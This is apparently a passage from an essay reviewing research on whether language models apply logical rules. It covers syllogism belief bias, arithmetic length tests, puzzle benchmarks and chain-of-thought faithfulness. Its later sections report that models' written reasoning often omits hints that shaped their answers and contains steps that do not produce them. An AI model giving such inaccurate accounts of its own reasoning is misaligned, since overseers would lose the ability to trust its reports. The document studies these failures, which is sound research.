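We could say that unit A computes "p or q", unit B computes "p and q", and the output is true if A is on and B is off. We could equally say that the network counts how many of p and q are true, since the sum of the two units always equals that count, and checks whether the count is 1. If we copy the state of both units from one input to another, the output changes exactly as each description predicts.

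But some descriptions don't fit this network. "Exclusive or" can also be defined as "p and not q, or q and not p". A network that computed it this way would need to distinguish the two cases, and here the units are in the same state for both. Looking inside the network therefore rules out an algorithm that the table of inputs and outputs does not, although more than one algorithm remains possible.

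The surviving descriptions of this small network agree on all four possible inputs, so the choice between them hardly matters for deciding which rule it follows. The choice matters more for a language model, because nobody can check every argument it might receive. People want to know the model's algorithm partly to predict how it will handle untested arguments, and two algorithms that fit the same tests may give different predictions. Méloux and colleagues point to a proposal that an explanation should have to satisfy several complementary criteria. That should reduce the number of candidates, though perhaps not always to one.

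### Putnam's rock

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended the much more extreme claim that every ordinary physical object runs every program that passes through a finite list of states without taking any input. Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock changes slightly all the time, so it is in three different physical states at noon, one o'clock and two o'clock. If we define A as the state it was in at noon or at two, and B as the state it was in at one, then the rock went from A to B to A, as the program requires.

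The same method works for a program of any length. Putnam used it against functionalism, but it is also a problem for the search for circuits. If a rock can run any program, we learn nothing about a network by finding that it runs one for modus ponens. Putnam's rival programs can also differ more than Kripke's rival functions, which agree with addition on every case so far, because the programs can have nothing in common except the time the rock takes to run them.

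Philosophers have given several replies. David Chalmers, among others, objected that a program specifies what would happen in circumstances that never arise, such as a different starting state, but the definitions of A and B describe only what the rock did that afternoon. Chalmers also argued that the states of most interesting programs have parts, such as the separate entries in a computer's memory, and that a physical system should have separate parts to match. A further objection is that someone has to watch the rock before defining its states, so the definitions only fit what has already happened and cannot predict anything.

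Patching meets the demand that an explanation cover other circumstances. Feucht and colleagues moved a state from a sum into a question about months, which created a situation that would not have arisen otherwise, and used their explanation to predict what the model would answer. Nobody can do the same with Putnam's rock, because his definitions don't specify what the rock would have done if something had moved it from state A to a different physical state.

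However, interventions alone are not enough. To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher also needs a map from the network's internal states to values of the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if such maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched with any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

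Powerful maps cause trouble because the reasoning can take place in the map rather than in the layer. Suppose an early layer only records the premises "If the valve is open, the tank drains" and "The valve is open". A sufficiently complicated map could take that record, apply modus ponens, and assign the result to the layer as its "conclusion". Similarly, the program that Putnam's rock runs exists only in the definitions of the rock's states. However, a map cannot restore information that a layer has lost. In the network for "exclusive or", no map from the two units could recover which of the two sentences was true.

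To match a network to an algorithm, most researchers use only linear maps, which can do little more than form weighted sums of a layer's values. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of a match doesn't require this restriction, which rests on the hypothesis that networks represent things linearly. They argue that without some such assumption, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a map for a better fit.

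Considering only linear maps is partly justified by how a transformer works. Each part of the network begins by forming weighted sums of the values it receives, so it can easily use whatever a linear map can extract from the previous layer. The network may also use information that a linear map can't extract, because later steps are not linear, so a researcher who considers only linear maps may overlook a more complicated code.

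A map can also be tested on cases that weren't used to choose it. Putnam's definitions of the rock's states would fail this test because they apply only to one particular afternoon. Feucht and colleagues fitted their maps for the circles to ordinary sums, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. Maps fitted to sums contain no information about the order of the months, so the model itself must have converted the altered total into a month.

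Restrictions of this kind rule out contrived interpretations of circuits, much as David Lewis hoped naturalness would rule out contrived interpretations of language. If a researcher fitted a linear map to a model's internal states for arguments about valves, and could then use the same map to control the model's conclusions in arguments about blickets, she would have about as much reason to say that the model applies modus ponens as researchers now have to say that Llama adds.

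## Tests that keep the form of an inference and change its content or length

Researchers can learn something about how a model reasons by changing the content or length of a problem while keeping its form. A model that applies modus ponens should do as well on an argument about blickets as on one about valves, because the rule does not depend on the subject. It may do worse on longer arguments, but only as much as limited memory and occasional slips would explain. A model that relies on associations should do worse when the subject is unfamiliar or the conclusion is false. One that has learned separately what to write for each length should fail abruptly at the first length it was not trained on. Researchers can run these tests without looking inside the network, so they can also test commercial models whose weights are secret.

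### Arguments with believable conclusions

Psychologists used such tests on people long before language models existed. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether conclusions followed from premises. In one example, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. The more believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes does not follow, because both premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

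In the first experiment, 92% of the 24 students accepted an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable, and 92% accepted a valid argument with a believable conclusion. Only 46% accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. A later experiment emphasized more strongly that participants should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, but 67% still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias, and researchers who study language models usually call it a content effect.

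In all three experiments the students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones, so they were not simply reporting what they believed. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes one explanation, that people accept believable conclusions without checking them and reason more carefully about unbelievable ones. *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that the average may mix two strategies, one based on validity and the other on belief. On either explanation, the students could reason from the premises but did not always do so.

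In 2024, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reported a similar bias in the models of the time. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten newer models on syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table shows the percentage of arguments that two of these models accepted as valid, alongside the students' figures.

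| Who judged | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Students, third experiment | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 |

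The students and the models judged different arguments, so small differences between their results mean little. But belief biased the two groups differently. The students mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments with true conclusions, while the models, when they answered immediately, were more likely to reject valid arguments with false conclusions. Most of the models' bias disappeared when they wrote out their reasoning first.

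Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the networks. They averaged a model's internal states for arguments it labeled valid, subtracted the average for arguments it labeled invalid, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The two directions were similar, with an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64 (1 would mean identical), while the validity direction bore little similarity to the directions for two unrelated distinctions. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's internal state could change whether it labeled an argument valid.

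When the researchers separated the two directions, the bias decreased and accuracy improved. This suggests that plausibility had been interfering with the model's judgments of validity, because a model that judged only by plausibility would have had no other basis for its answers. The result also fits the earlier evidence that stored knowledge can override a general mechanism for syllogisms.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often reach the same biased verdict with a chain of thought as they do when answering immediately, even when they are prompted to ignore whether the statements are plausible. The models in that study could write at most 512 tokens, including the answer.

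The best models of 2025 showed almost no content effect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms in four versions each. Some versions replaced ordinary words with invented ones such as "blargs" and "zimons", and some reversed the order of the premises. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of the arguments correctly and gave the same verdict on all four versions 99% of the time. When logic and belief conflicted, it was still right 99.2% of the time, whereas the students tested by Evans and colleagues were right between 27% and 48% of the time.

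At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 3B did 46.9 percentage points worse when logic and belief conflicted, but most of that gap probably isn't due to belief. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions about blargs as unbelievable, so most arguments in the conflict group are valid and most in the agreement group are invalid. A model that called every argument invalid would get 26% of the conflict group and 78% of the agreement group right, a gap of 52 points without any influence from belief. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. The problem hardly affects the best models, which did well on both groups.

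A nearly perfect score on syllogisms with invented words is good evidence that a model responds to their form. It is weaker evidence that the model has a general procedure for working out what follows, because there are only 256 forms of syllogism. Students once memorised the valid ones using Latin verses, and a model could have learned a similar list. Changing the content of the syllogisms would not reveal this, but testing longer arguments could, because the list would be useless for an argument with thirty premises.

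Tests of valid inference can also miss some effects of belief. *DERELAB* (2026) studied defeasible reasoning, in which new information can undermine a reasonable conclusion. For example, someone who sees a gauge reading zero may conclude that the tank is empty, but should reconsider after learning that the gauge is broken. When an update weakened a conclusion, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "no" only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B also had a strong bias, but extended thinking suppressed it. Adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, so a model that rarely revises its conclusions could still get every syllogism right.

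### The same problem with new numbers

A word problem also keeps its form when its subject and numbers change. In 2024, researchers at Apple turned school mathematics problems into templates for a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic. The models they tested, which are now several generations old, often did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when the problem included an irrelevant detail.

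In 2026, Barman and colleagues ran a more informative version of this test by also asking for the formula behind each answer. They tested ten models that anyone can download, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. In one of their 214 pairs of problems, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The paired problem is about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, reserves 89, uses 53 and sells the rest for $17 each. Both problems have the form (a − b − c) × d.

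The researchers asked a model to solve the second problem directly. Separately, they asked it for a formula for the first problem, then gave the formula back and asked the model to apply it to the second. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly almost equally well, getting 91.6% and 90.2% right. When they had to use the formula, the larger model got 86.9% right and the smaller one only 72.0%. A test that scored only final answers would have missed most of this difference.

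The researchers then made the numbers larger, up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score for applying its formula fell from 86.9% to 43.5%. In both conditions, it found the right formula for 191 problems. It then correctly answered 181 of them with the original numbers, but only 90 with the largest. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still found the right formula more than 85% of the time.

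Most of this looks like difficulty with calculation. When Qwen3-32B received the same values for a, b, c and d without having to use its own formula, it got 45.3% right, about the same as when it had to use the formula. A person who understood the formula perfectly would also make mistakes if she had to multiply 13-digit numbers with little room for working. The models had at most 1,024 tokens for an answer, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3's extended thinking.

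Another of their experiments shows how much it can help a model to write out intermediate results. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.6% of single operations right. Given a numbered list of several operations, it got 27.5% right when asked only for the final result and 97.2% right when asked for the intermediate results. The rule was in the prompt both times, so the model cannot have scored lower because it lacked the rule. We would expect the lower score if one pass through the network can carry out only a few dependent steps.

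A model can also answer correctly without reasoning soundly. In 500 yes-or-no geometry problems, the prompt stated the rule and asked the model to show its calculation. OLMo 2 32B answered 57.4% of the problems correctly, which is little better than guessing, since the correct answer was "yes" for half of them. It gave a sound derivation for only 17.6% of the problems. Qwen3-32B answered only slightly more problems correctly, but almost all of its correct answers came with sound derivations.

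Barman and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They supplied the variables, so the models never had to decide which features of a problem mattered. The original problems may have been in the models' training data, and no one independently checked the new versions. Some of the enlarged numbers describe impossible situations. In a test with simpler problems, they accepted only formulas that matched theirs exactly and marked equivalent ones wrong. They therefore do not claim to have shown that models fail under all conditions. They also report no human scores, which would help us judge how bad the models' errors are.

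### Longer sums

Addition is a good test of length because longer numbers require more steps but no new rule. Barman and colleagues argue a model that has learned the rule should be able to apply it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually as memory and precision run out. A sudden drop in accuracy just beyond the lengths in its training data would suggest that it had learned something tied to those lengths.

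They trained several small models on sums with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on sums with slightly longer numbers. The table gives the percentage of sums that two of the models got exactly right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
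| Qwen3 0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

Random slips cannot explain the first two rows. If Llama made occasional errors with each digit, one more digit would make it only slightly less accurate. Its behaviour is more like quus, a function that matches addition only up to a limit.

However, the third row shows that the network may have failed on longer numbers because it could not line up their digits, even if it could add the digits in each column. The column markers identified which digits belonged in the same column but gave no information about carrying or how to add two digits, yet they raised the network's score on slightly longer numbers from zero to 72.9%. Barman and colleagues say that the markers help because they restrict how the network can extend its finite training. They also admit that tests with longer numbers measure two abilities at once, representing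 the numbers and adding them.

In another experiment, the researchers put the rule in the prompt. At each step, the model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, put the last digit of the result in front of the digits already written, and remove the last digits of both numbers. It had to write down every intermediate state and then the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%.

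If a model has a constant chance of error per digit and gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B got 39%, which is close enough, with 100 sums at each length, for such errors to explain most of its decline. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama, so something other than a constant error rate must have gone wrong there.

However, Qwen3-32B's written states show that it was not applying the supplied rule. The paper's main text reports that the model ran the rule correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, but an appendix reports that it did so for none of them, even under more lenient marking. Across all lengths, the model removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps. But it got the carry right in only 49.4%, about the same as if it had always written the same carry, and the new digit of the sum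 in only 14.2%. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the sum. Its last state would have given 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460.

Errors in most of the digits are too many to be slips in applying the supplied rule. The model must have found its correct sums in some other way, perhaps with a circuit for addition like those found in other models. So the experiment shows that Qwen3-32B failed to carry out a procedure in a prompt, which doesn't mean that it can't add. The prompt still helped with long numbers. Without it, the model got only 26% of 35-digit sums right when asked for the sum alone, and 14% when simply asked to work step by step. Removing the digits one at a time may have helped it keep track of the columns.

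Barman and colleagues also tested a logical word by asking Llama 3.1 70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The model did better on short and moderately long sequences if the prompt told it to scan from left to right and switch to "false" at the first negative number, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They then trained small networks from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers. Networks that learned to write down after each number whether all the numbers so far were positive stayed accurate on longer sequences than networks that learned only the final answers, but their accuracy also collapsed eventually.

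Other research suggests that some failures on longer problems come from a lack of memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained state-space models, which are an alternative to transformers and have a fixed-size working memory, to use an external memory. The models could then solve problems with 1,000 values in which each value depends on earlier ones. They improved less on the Towers of Hanoi, where the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. If a system succeeds once it can store its intermediate results, it probably already had the right procedure for each step, or had at least learned one that works at any length.

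*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter about mistakes, arguing that a model that gets 95% of sums right has not "basically learned" addition, because a child who understands addition does not occasionally work out 2 + 2 as 5. A mistake on such a simple sum might make us doubt that a model can add, but people who understand addition do make mistakes in long sums.

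Barman and colleagues conclude from their results that models have not fully mastered abstraction or recursion. This conclusion depends on the pattern of errors, not on Kripke's argument, which would apply equally to a model that got every sum right. A collapse just past the training lengths is good evidence that a network lacks a procedure that works at any length, whereas a gradual decline is compatible with having one. Success on longer numbers can exclude some rivals to addition, though not all of them. If the model with column markers had also added 100-digit numbers correctly, for example, we could rule out any rule that stopped working at 21 digits.

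### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The best-known tests of length use puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025) compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that answer without long reasoning. The ordinary versions did better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately difficult ones. Both failed completely on the hardest puzzles, however much computation they had. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the reasoning models also wrote much less once a puzzle was too difficult for them.

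One of the puzzles was the Towers of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models stopped because their answers were getting too long. It cites a model that described the pattern of moves and then wrote that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Such a model has not completed the task, but stopping early is weak evidence that it couldn't work out the next move.

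This objection is convincing for fifteen disks but less so for eight, which need only 255 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that the original study already found almost complete collapse at around that size. A list of 255 moves takes at most a few thousand tokens, so length alone is unlikely to have stopped the models.

An accumulation of small errors is a better explanation. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and varied how many they had to give. It labelled the disks in a random order so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, much as in the Apple study, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. Other causes might produce a similar curve, but we need not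 suppose that the models' reasoning broke down at some level of difficulty.

Slips would also explain a result that surprised the Apple researchers. When they gave the models an algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. They took this as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps. But if a model already knows the strategy and fails because it loses track or makes a random error, telling it the strategy again probably wouldn't help much.

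A more direct test keeps the steps but removes the length. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy in the prompt and has the model either carry out the whole solution in one run or make each move separately, knowing only the current position. If a model fails when it does the whole solution in one run but makes nearly every separate move correctly, its problem is with long runs rather than the rule for choosing a move. The system that completed more than a million moves without an error also handled each move separately, though it used voting too.

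The other disputed puzzle was River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and no one may be left with someone else's partner unless their own partner is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The Apple study made the mistake of including such cases and counting the models' answers as failures.

The researchers replied that the models had already started to fail with three pairs, which is solvable. Those failures are harder to attribute to length. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible arrangements for n pairs as 2²ⁿ⁺¹, which is only 128 for three pairs, and many of those break the rules. But one forbidden arrangement makes the whole solution invalid, and the model has to find the sequence of moves as well as check each one. A model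 could therefore fail because it searched badly, even if it could reliably tell whether an arrangement was allowed. A researcher could test this by showing the model single arrangements and asking which of them break the rules.

The same paper tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and other models on nine puzzles. These two are much stronger than the models in the Apple study, but the paper still reports limits that depend on complexity. Every finite reasoner has such limits, so they do not show that the newer models lack a rule. To tell whether they do, we would need to know whether their accuracy falls gradually or all at once, and whether they can still make the right move when shown the position where they went wrong.

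## Whether the written chain of thought is the reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps helped models in several of these tests. It removed most of the belief bias from their judgments about syllogisms, and it let Llama 3.1 8B carry out lists of operations that it otherwise got wrong. But Qwen3-32B wrote a zero for every digit of a sum and then gave the correct total, so a model can give a right answer after writing steps that do not lead to it. To tell whether a model inferred validly, we need to know both whether the written steps are valid and what they contributed to the answer.

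### Three roles for the text

The written chain of thought might be the computation, as when someone does long division on paper and needs each line to work out the next. It might instead be a report of a computation that took place inside the network, like someone's account of a sum they did in their head. Or it might improve the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning, for example because every extra token gives the network another pass before it answers.

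Researchers can distinguish these roles by interfering with the text. The table shows what each role predicts.

| Role of the text | Deleting all of it | Altering one step | Replacing it with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Accuracy falls | The answer changes to fit the altered step | Accuracy falls |
| Report | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Help unrelated to meaning | Accuracy falls | Little effect | Little effect |

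Real chains of thought can mix these roles from one sentence to the next. The text could also be a computation in a code other than English. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the tokens as carrying the state of a process from one forward pass to the next, and warns that the process may not use them according to the meaning a reader sees in them.

The word "faithful" can obscure whether a chain of thought is part of the computation or a report of it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts a chain as faithful only if the prompt influences the answer through it. A chain could fail that test and still correctly report what happened inside the network, just as a person can accurately describe arithmetic she did in her head.

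Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut its chains short and compared its answers with those it gave after the full text. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots in place of the text brought no gain in accuracy. Paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals, so the model was not relying on a code hidden in the wording. For that model, the text seems to have been part of the computation in algebra but to have mostly had no effect on the answers in science. The model is now several generations old, but newer models' reliance on the chain also varies by task.

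### Causes that the text leaves out

Another kind of test puts a hint in the question and checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models were influenced by features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, but never mentioned them in their chains of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

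Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. The rates also depend on how the chains are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A chain of thought that omits a hint which influenced the answer is an incomplete report, but its steps may still have contributed to the answer. Suppose a user asks about the valve and adds, "I think the tank stays full." The model might write that a blockage could stop the flow, conclude that the tank stays full, and never mention the user's remark. The remark may have influenced which steps the model wrote, and those steps, though a rationalisation, may then have produced the answer.

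Outsiders cannot easily run these tests on the newest commercial models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of their reasoning models, and that researchers at these companies disagree about how reliable the chains are.

### Traces from the wrong maze

A chain of thought in English is hard to check because readers can interpret it in several ways. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The intermediate text came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell it has found so far. The text recorded each cell the algorithm added to its list or finished with, and a program could check every entry.

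One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its solution and a trace, which is a record of the search for that solution. It solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, compared with 10.0% for a model that had learned from solutions alone. Another model learned from the same mazes and solutions, but each maze came with a different maze's trace. It solved 83.3%, although none of its correct solutions followed a valid trace. Further training that rewarded only correct solutions raised its score to 93.4%, still without any valid traces.

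So intermediate text can help a lot without describing the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers, compares it to mumbling words to jog one's memory. His research group also wrote *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025).

The experiment is weaker evidence about models that learned from correct traces, because a network can learn to use the meaning of a trace only when it helps. In the first model, 97.7% of the correct solutions followed a completely valid trace. When the researchers shuffled only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the shuffled share increased. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But accuracy could also have fallen at first because models trained on mostly correct traces relied on the traces' content.

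On harder mazes, correct solutions were less likely to follow a valid trace. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and gave it mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. It solved 16.2% of them, and only 51.8% of those solutions followed a valid trace. A single illegal entry makes a trace invalid, however, so some of the invalid traces may still have provided most of what the model needed to solve the maze.

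### Dots in place of words

Intermediate tokens can help a model even when they are only dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) trained a small network to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero, digit by digit and ignoring carries. The network got every problem right when it could produce a row of dots first, but failed when it had to answer immediately. To learn to use the dots, it needed training on worked solutions whose parts did not depend on one another.

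The largest models no longer need such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as "ab is 51, da is 2ab − 21, so what is 3da − 79?" Here da is 81 and the answer is 164. The model's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% when there were dots between the question and the answer. Dots before the question did not help, which suggests that the network used the dots after the question to work on the problem.

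The researchers could read many intermediate values from the network's internal states at the dots. They then copied these states from one problem into a second that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the answer 34.7% of the time but produced the first problem's answer only 6.4% of the time. The dots therefore carried information that the model used, though it probably had other ways to reach the answer.

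Dots cannot replace every chain of thought. A written "81" becomes input for the next pass, but a dot is the same whatever the network has worked out, so it cannot feed a result back as input. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots can help with calculations that run side by side, but do not increase the number of steps that can depend on one another. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out a solution, Brauer and colleagues found that each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead, the values were spread out much as they are when the model answers immediately.

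### Answers that come before the text ends

The internal states of some models encode the final answer long before the written chain of thought reaches it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal states partway through a chain. They also interrupted the model and made it answer at once. For comparison, they had another language model check whether the text so far had reached a conclusion.

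On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer could often be detected inside the model almost from the start, while the model was still writing text that seemed to work towards an answer. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the internal evidence and the text approached the answer together. The average difference between their rates of progress was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the models once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

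Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, replaced the model's thinking text with a sentence in which the model says it has finished thinking. On problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, with a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% this way and 28.9% with its usual thinking. The low limit probably explains much of this difference, because a model still thinking when it reached the limit had to answer at once. Without a limit, skipping the thinking usually lowered accuracy on a single attempt, except in formal theorem proving. The experiment shows that the model could often do without the long thinking text, but it doesn't test whether the model needs written steps, because the model still wrote a step-by-step solution before its answer. *AdaptThink* (2025) likewise reports that the thinking text helps notably only on difficult problems.

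### Steps that do little and steps that do a lot

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the contribution of individual steps. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how the probability of its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes:

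score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability of the answer by 0.01 when the earlier steps are intact, because they already support it, and by 0.31 when they are not intact. The step's score is the average, 0.16. Using only the first measurement would have missed the step's effect.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. In some of them, the model correctly checked its earlier work but then ignored the check. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps hardly affected accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring ones quickly reduced it.

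The score probably underestimates how much plans matter. A sentence such as "Let me convert this to decimal first" may determine the rest of the solution, but it won't help a model that has to answer immediately. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by letting the model continue. They restarted a chain 100 times from the same point and compared the final answers that followed one sentence with those that followed sentences with a different meaning. The earlier text was the same and the model sampled the next sentence at random, so a systematic difference in the answers must have come from that sentence and what followed it.

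Calculations seemed to matter most when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, but plans and sentences that reconsidered earlier work mattered more when they let it continue. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. A sentence that makes the model reconsider this shortcut can therefore matter more than any of the calculations. The main analysis covered only 20 chains of thought from one model, on problems it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

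A step can also contribute to the answer even if removing it changes nothing, because another step may supply the same result. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect and attributes this to redundancy.

The most direct evidence that models use written steps comes from an experiment in which researchers predicted the new answer that a change to the model's internal state would produce. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models lists of facts about things with invented names and asked questions that required following two to six facts in a row. The models wrote down each intermediate name. The researchers then replaced the internal state at one of these names with the state for a different name, from which the remaining facts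 led to a different answer.

Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. Doing the same at a random position in the text produced that answer in only 11.3%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases overall, but this fell from 68.4% with two facts to 29.7% with six. The researchers included only runs where the model had answered correctly in the required format, and the task was much simpler than ordinary reasoning. But since the names were invented, the models could not have relied on what they had learned about real things.

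Changing the written name itself had a larger effect, producing the predicted answer for Qwen3-4B in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much models depend on their written steps. But replacing the state may have had a smaller effect because they replaced it in only one layer, which left the original name available to later tokens from the layers below. Editing the text seems the more direct test of whether the text is part of the computation.

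### Two traces about the valve

Suppose a user gives a model the premises "If the valve is open, the tank drains" and "The valve is open", and asks whether the tank drains. The model writes: "The first premise says that the tank drains if the valve is open. The second says that the valve is open. So the tank drains." It then answers "yes". The model still answers "yes" when a researcher deletes these sentences, replaces them with dots, or replaces them with a passage about cooking.

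The written argument is valid, but it is not how the model reached its answer. If a general mechanism for conditionals had already produced the answer from the premises, the model still inferred it validly, and the written argument is a fairly accurate report of that inference. If the answer came from an association between open valves and draining tanks, the model did not infer it validly. The researcher could learn more by replacing the valves and tanks in the prompt with made-up objects such as blickets than by studying the written argument.

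A researcher testing whether a model relies on its written reasoning should be careful about changing a step to "The valve is shut" when the prompt says the valve is open. A model that ignores the changed step might be reasoning well. Many faithfulness tests have this problem, because they count a model as relying on its text only if it accepts mistakes that a careful reasoner would notice.

Suppose we add a third premise, "If the tank drains, the pump stops", and the user asks whether the pump stops. The model writes, "The valve is open, so the tank does not drain. So the pump stops." Its answer, "yes", is correct, although neither step is a valid inference. The researcher corrects the first step to "so the tank drains" and lets the model continue from there.

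If the model now answers "no", it was probably using its written step. In that case, it had treated the third premise as if it said that the pump stops when the tank does not drain, and its two mistakes had cancelled out, so it gave the right answer without inferring it validly. If it still answers "yes", the faulty step may not have affected the answer. The model may have made a valid inference inside the network, applying modus ponens twice, and then reported it incorrectly. But a model that usually says "yes" would also answer "yes" here, so the researcher would also have to try premises from which it follows that the pump keeps running.

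### Whether an idle step means anything to the model

If replacing a step with nonsense leaves the answer unchanged, that one test cannot establish that the step meant nothing to the model. A proof may state the same result twice, and both statements have meaning even though the proof needs only one. The model might also use the step to answer a different question.

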